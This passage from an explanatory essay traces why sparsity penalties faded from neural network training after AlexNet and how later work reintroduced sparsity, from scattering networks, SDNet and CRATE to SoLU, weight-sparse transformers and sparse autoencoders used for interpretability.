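Nearly a decade after his own work on learning features from unlabelled data, Ng also conceded in a letter, *Unsupervised Learning Ascendent*, that it had "contributed only marginally to practical performance back then". This fits his slides, which show a gain of 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR. But he wrote the letter to welcome the return of learning from unlabelled data, which he credited to larger datasets, more computation and new algorithms. He thought the idea had come too early, and did not discuss whether sparsity had been part of the problem.

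In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, gives a less practical reason for preferring labels. He calls unsupervised learning "mysterious", whereas "we know why supervised learning works". In supervised training, the loss measures what the researcher wants. A low reconstruction error or a sparse code is useful only if it helps with a later task, and nobody could predict when it would.

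Among these accounts, only Paine and colleagues give a reason specific to sparse coding. They wrote in 2014 that earlier convolutional systems based on it "had limitations because they used an iterative procedure for inference", meaning that the systems had to search for a code for each input. This supports the explanation based on the amount of computation required, but only for sparse coding.

Hindsight has probably made this history seem simpler than it was. Dieleman says that people adopted ReLUs and dropout and "discovered that pre-training was no longer beneficial". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used both in 2012 while still expecting pretraining to help. At least for AlexNet, then, the decision to skip pretraining came before the discovery that it was no longer beneficial. People looking back know that supervised training won, and can easily assume that researchers chose it for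 the reasons it later succeeded.

Researchers also had little reason to explain why they left out a sparsity penalty, since readers expect a paper to justify what it adds to a network, but not every term missing from the loss. Their silence is therefore weak evidence, because they may have tried the penalty and found it useless, or never thought of it.

Ng has recalled being excited about sparse coding and related ideas before the success of supervised learning distracted him and others. If he is right, many researchers moved on without deciding that sparsity had failed. That would also explain why nobody published a test of a sparsity penalty in a network like AlexNet.

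## What happened when explicit sparsity was brought back

Nobody tested a sparsity penalty in AlexNet, but since the late 2010s several groups have built sparsity into much larger networks. Their results provide evidence on all three explanations for sparsity's decline: accuracy, computation and interpretability.

### Pretraining returned without the penalty

The unsupervised stage, where researchers had applied most sparsity penalties, came back. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a critical part of modern large-scale systems for language, images and speech. Most people now call it self-supervised learning, because the training targets come from the data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Contrastive learning trains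 a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image, and dissimilar representations to copies of different images.

The losses for these tasks measure only how well the network predicts, fills in or matches. They don't normally include a term for how many units are active.

Ge and colleagues' theory shows why such a stage can help without one. Their method first fits a model to m unlabelled examples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the data most probable. It then trains a predictor on n labelled examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the extra error are

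labels only: √(C_both / n)

with pretraining: √(C_rep / m) + √(C_pred / n)

Here C measures the size of the family of functions the method can choose from. C_rep is for the representation, C_pred is for the predictor built on top of it, and C_both is for the two together. Suppose C_rep is 10,000, C_pred is 100 and C_both is 10,100, with 100,000 labelled examples and 100 million unlabelled ones. The bound is then about 0.32 with labels only and about 0.04 with pretraining. Pretraining's advantage depends on having far more unlabelled data than labelled data, which fits the CIFAR-10 results from Paine's group.

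The theory does need the unlabelled data to contain some information about the representation. If the inputs are random noise, for example, no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which combinations of input entries matter for the labels. One way to link the data to a useful representation was to assume that a few atoms explain each input. But Ge and colleagues prove that their condition covers several other settings, including contrastive learning, none of which uses a sparsity penalty.

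The decline of unsupervised pretraining can explain why many researchers stopped using the sparsity penalty around 2012, but not why they didn't add it again when pretraining returned. The extra computation is an even weaker explanation for leaving it out, because an L1 penalty would have added almost nothing to the enormous amount that pretraining now used.

### A sparse code that passed AlexNet

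Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, tested sparse coding on ImageNet in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It works in three stages:

1. A scattering transform filters the image twice with wavelets, which are small wave patterns at fixed scales and angles, and averages the rectified results over neighbourhoods. It involves no learning.
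2. A learned linear step shortens the result, and the network then computes a non-negative sparse code at each of 14 × 14 positions, using a dictionary of 2,048 atoms.
3. A classifier like AlexNet's, with two hidden layers of 4,096 ReLUs, predicts the label.

The network learns both its dictionary and its classifier from labels. It computes each code in 12 steps, gradually lowering a threshold that starts high, and the gradient of the classification loss passes back through all 12. Rigamonti and colleagues had limited their 2011 claim to codes learned without labels, so it did not cover training of this kind.

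| Features given to the classifier | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scattering transform alone | 42.0% |
| AlexNet's convolutional features | 56.5% |
| Scattering, then three ordinary learned layers | 57.0% |
| Scattering, then the sparse code | 59.2% |
| Scattering, then a code with a separately learned encoding matrix | 62.8% |

The sparse code beat AlexNet by 2.7 points with only about 4% of its coefficients non-zero. This level of sparsity was learned, since training on the labels also set the penalty weight λ. In the Lausanne experiments, accuracy had collapsed when 11% of coefficients were non-zero, but those codes had to reconstruct the whole image. This one could keep the parts that distinguished the categories and discard about half of its input, which Zarka and colleagues interpret as mostly clutter.

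The table also contains a control, *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), which had already matched AlexNet without a sparse code by putting three ordinary learned layers on top of wavelet features. Those layers account for 15 of the 17 points that the sparse code added, so most of the improvement came from learning from the labels. The remaining two points may come from sparsity or from other differences between the systems.

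The last row is less favourable to sparse coding. The strict version uses the same matrix to encode the input and to reconstruct it. When Zarka and colleagues trained a separate encoding matrix, much as Gregor and LeCun had done, accuracy rose by 3.6 points, but the output no longer minimised the L1 objective.

AlexNet was also seven years old by then. A 152-layer ResNet reached 94.1% top-5 accuracy on the same software's figures, against 81.0% for the strict sparse code. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) narrowed that gap by applying thresholds at every scale of a scattering network instead of once at the end. The resulting network had a lower ImageNet error than ResNet-18, a small ResNet.

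### Sparse coding as a layer in a ResNet

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*. They replaced the first convolutional layer of two standard ResNets with one that computes a convolutional sparse code, using the same kind of objective as the Lausanne group. They then trained all the layers of the resulting networks, called SDNets, on labels.

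| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Training images per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.98% | 2,100 | 24.1 GB |
| SDNet-18 | 69.47% | 1,800 | 37.6 GB |
| ResNet-34 | 72.83% | 1,400 | 32.3 GB |
| SDNet-34 | 72.67% | 1,200 | 46.4 GB |
| Earlier patch-based sparse coding network | 70.42% | 51 | 95.1 GB |

SDNet was slightly better at one size and slightly worse at the other, so the sparse layer made essentially no difference on clean images. Replacing every convolutional layer instead of only the first gave nearly the same results, 69.37% and 72.54%.

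The last column and the last row concern computing requirements. The earlier network, which coded overlapping patches separately, trained about 40 times more slowly than ResNet-18. Dai and colleagues avoided this by coding the whole image at once and running only two steps of the search. Two steps give a rough approximation to the sparse code, but running eight raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Their network trained 14% more slowly than ResNet-18 and used about 56% more memory. By 2022, a sparse coding layer was therefore practical to train, but most people still had no reason to use one for clean images.

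Explicit sparsity did help with noisy images. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, ResNet-18 averaged 44.4% accuracy and SDNet-18 averaged 50.6%. Raising λ at test time to suit the amount of noise, without retraining, increased SDNet-18's average to 64.9%. Rigamonti and colleagues had seen the same advantage in a shallow system, and these results showed it in a deep network trained on labels. Choosing λ, though, requires knowing what type of noise to expect.

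SDNet-18 also seemed to resist images altered to fool it. Its accuracy on them rose from 0.1% to 35.2% after Dai and colleagues retuned λ. The second figure probably overstates its resistance, because they designed the alterations against the network with its original λ. An attacker who knew the new value could lower the accuracy further.

### The CRATE transformers

By the 2020s most leading networks were transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as small patches of an image. Each layer first combines information across tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token separately in a block called the MLP.

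Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derived a transformer called CRATE from an objective that includes sparsity:

maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z holds the activations for all the tokens, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero ones. R estimates the number of bits needed to encode the tokens together, and Rᶜ estimates the number needed after sorting them into learned low-dimensional groups. When R is high and Rᶜ is low, the groups differ from each other and each one is compact.

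Each CRATE layer takes two steps towards this objective. The first reduces Rᶜ and turns out to look much like attention. The second replaces the MLP with one step of soft-thresholding:

Z ← ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

Y is the output of the first step, D is a learned dictionary, η is the step size and ηλ is the threshold. Unusually, the explicit sparsity objective determines the design of the layer, but the ordinary classification loss trains the weights.

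| Network | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the accuracies of CRATE and ViT, the standard vision transformer, as similar, which is fair for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small. But ViT-Tiny did slightly better than CRATE-Large with less than a thirteenth of the parameters, and making CRATE more than three times larger raised its accuracy by only half a point.

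Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, found ways to scale it up. They pretrained on the larger, labelled ImageNet-21K and made three changes to the sparse coding block:

- A dictionary with four times as many atoms raised accuracy by 5.3 points.
- A separate dictionary for turning the code back into activations added 2.0.
- Adding the block's input to its output gave another 0.7.

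All three changes also make the block more like the MLP in an ordinary transformer, which has a wide hidden layer, separate input and output matrices, and a connection that skips the block. The block kept the threshold and the two-step search. With nearly the same amount of computation, the large version reached 84.6% and the corresponding ViT reached 85.2%.

The gap was wider in language. A CRATE model with 120 million parameters had a next-token prediction loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for GPT-2 with 124 million, so its perplexity was about a third higher. Yang and colleagues stopped training CRATE at 55% of the planned steps, and further training might have closed some of the gap. Even so, the result does not support Khan and Stavness's suggestion that sparse activations suit language better than images.

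It's also doubtful that CRATE's layers do what the theory intends. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a mistake in the approximation behind the attention step. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms of quantities v that are at least 1, and near 1

log v ≈ (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)²

The derivation drops the first part to get a formula that resembles attention. The remaining part, −½(v − 1)², decreases as v grows, so a step meant to reduce v increases it. In a 12-layer experiment with attention alone, Rᶜ did increase.

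In complete networks with untrained weights, the overall objective still improved through the first nine layers, perhaps because thresholding also did some of the compression. Training on labels then worsened the objective at nearly every layer. This result is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that training made their layers compress and sparsify better, though the two groups used different datasets and didn't measure quite the same quantity.

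Hu and colleagues then added the objective to the training loss as a penalty, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consistently improved. This is close to the experiment that nobody ran on AlexNet, and the result favours the penalty. It is limited evidence for sparsity, though, because the penalty also contained the two coding terms, either of which could have produced the improvement, and because both datasets are small enough for many kinds of regularisation to help.

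*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents CRATE's accuracy as comparable to ViT's when both are fine-tuned on new tasks. Comparable accuracy is about the most that any of these sparse networks has achieved on clean images. Their designers believed in sparsity and worked hard to make it succeed, so the results are probably near the best case for it. They show that sparse coding can work on ImageNet, but not that leaving it out lowered the field's accuracy.

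### Sparsity for the sake of reading the network

Other researchers brought sparsity back to learn what individual units represent. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in a vision network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

A possible cause is superposition. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units but could use 5,000 rare features. It can represent each feature as a pattern across several units. These patterns overlap, which causes errors only when features with overlapping patterns occur together, and that is unusual if the features are rare. On this account, the network already uses something like a sparse code, but its atoms are patterns across units rather than single units. Someone who wants to interpret a network can either train it to have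 less superposition or look for the atoms after training.

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took the first approach. They changed the activation function of a transformer's MLP units to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. The activation function multiplies each unit's input by its share. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong units suppress weak ones. A feature that occupies one unit, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four units, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. The network therefore does better if it gives each feature its own unit.

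This brings back competition between units, which VGG's designers dropped in 2014 because it did not improve accuracy. Like CRATE, it adds no term to the loss.

Changing the activation function on its own made networks perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding an extra normalisation step after the function removed this loss. People who didn't know which network a unit came from could then quickly find a plausible meaning for 60% of units, compared with 35% in ordinary networks, although the improvement was smaller in the largest models.

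Elhage and colleagues suspected that this was partly an illusion. The extra normalisation rescales each set of activations, so it can restore a feature that SoLU has shrunk. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read and others harder to find. They still considered the change worthwhile because it increased the number of units they could understand.

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, used CRATE for the same purpose. They trained language models the size of GPT-2 and scored how well a description of each unit predicted when it would be active. CRATE scored up to 103% higher than the standard design. Yang and colleagues had found that CRATE had a higher loss on language. Together, the results suggest that CRATE is easier to interpret but less accurate, though the two groups used different versions of it.

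### Networks with very few connections

The most extreme example is a constraint on weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Gao and colleagues also imposed a mild limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be non-zero. Only the limit on activations is the kind of explicit sparsity objective that declined after 2012.

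The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target, and called what was left a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit needs nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the network predicts the matching mark.

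Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse network had taught them something about dense ones. However, they had chosen circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

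The drawbacks were much greater than SoLU's. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the models worse at predicting code. Making the models larger improved both prediction and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

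*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in one of these code models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary language model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

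But more sparsity doesn't always make a network easier to interpret. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports what its subtitle calls a catastrophic collapse of interpretability. After sparsification, about 60% of the 8,192 units in a layer were dead, meaning almost never active, on a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Only 592 units counted as specialised, or 1,313 under a much looser definition. Subramanian and colleagues also objected to the L1 penalty for word vectors partly because of dead units.

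### Sparse autoencoders on finished networks

The second approach to superposition leaves the network alone. Researchers run a trained network on a large amount of text, record the activations of one layer, and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild them:

minimise ‖a − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where h = ReLU(Ea + b)

Here a is a vector of recorded activations, E and b are the encoder's weights and biases, h is the sparse code and D is the dictionary. The code usually has many more entries than the layer has units, so features that overlapped in the network can each have their own entry. Researchers used nearly the same method for pretraining before 2012, but with different inputs. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied much the same method to word vectors that had already been trained.

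An L1 penalty on a network's own activations can make the network less accurate, because the penalty and the training loss both affect the same weights. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights, so researchers can get a sparse description of the activations without reducing the original network's accuracy, however strong the penalty. This removes the strongest practical objection to the penalty.

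Accuracy drops again when researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network, for instance to change a feature and see how the output responds, because later layers receive activations that differ from the ones they learned to use. The penalty causes part of this error. In the earlier example with the input (1, 1) and λ = 0.2, sparse coding chose the right atom but shrank its coefficient, so the reconstruction is only about (0.93, 0.93).

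Bai and Ma treat this error as a main reason to build sparsity into the network instead. They also cite earlier findings that the number of interpretable features drops sharply in deeper models, and that sparse autoencoders need long training and extensive tuning. In 2012, Bengio had made similar complaints about tuning unsupervised pretraining. These difficulties evidently didn't stop people who wanted interpretable features from using sparse autoencoders.

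Variants of the sparse autoencoder have performed reasonably well. A transcoder uses a sparse hidden layer to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it describes the block's computation as well as its activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

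By 2025 the main dispute was over whether such descriptions show how a network really works. Gao and colleagues accept that these descriptions have made progress on superposition, but argue that the resulting circuits hide complicated computations that nobody fully understands, and may partly reflect the researchers' choice of description. They therefore trained sparse networks from scratch. But to connect those networks to existing dense models, they trained "bridges" between the two sets of activations, and they note that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder. The results were preliminary, but the group best known for training sparse networks still needed sparse autoencoders to study ordinary models.

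### Motives in 2012

The stated aims have clearly changed. Elhage, Bai and Gao's groups all justify sparsity as a way to make networks easier for people to interpret, and two of the three report that it reduced performance at some stage. The interpretability explanation predicts this for researchers who have that goal, but this doesn't show that researchers in 2012 gave up sparsity because they lacked that goal.

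An image researcher in 2012 who did want to understand a network would have needed sparsity less than these groups did. Elhage and colleagues say that many units in vision networks have clear meanings, and that polysemantic units seem especially common in transformer language models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found faults in AlexNet by looking at pictures of what its filters responded to.

Interest in interpretability also hasn't made the sparsity penalty a common part of network training again. Most people who use the penalty today apply it to a copy of a finished network's activations, and the OpenAI group doesn't expect its own sparse models to compete with the best dense ones. Researchers who wanted interpretability in 2012 might well have made the same choice, training AlexNet without a sparsity term and fitting a sparse autoencoder to it afterwards. They already had the method, which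 Ng had described in his lecture notes a year earlier.
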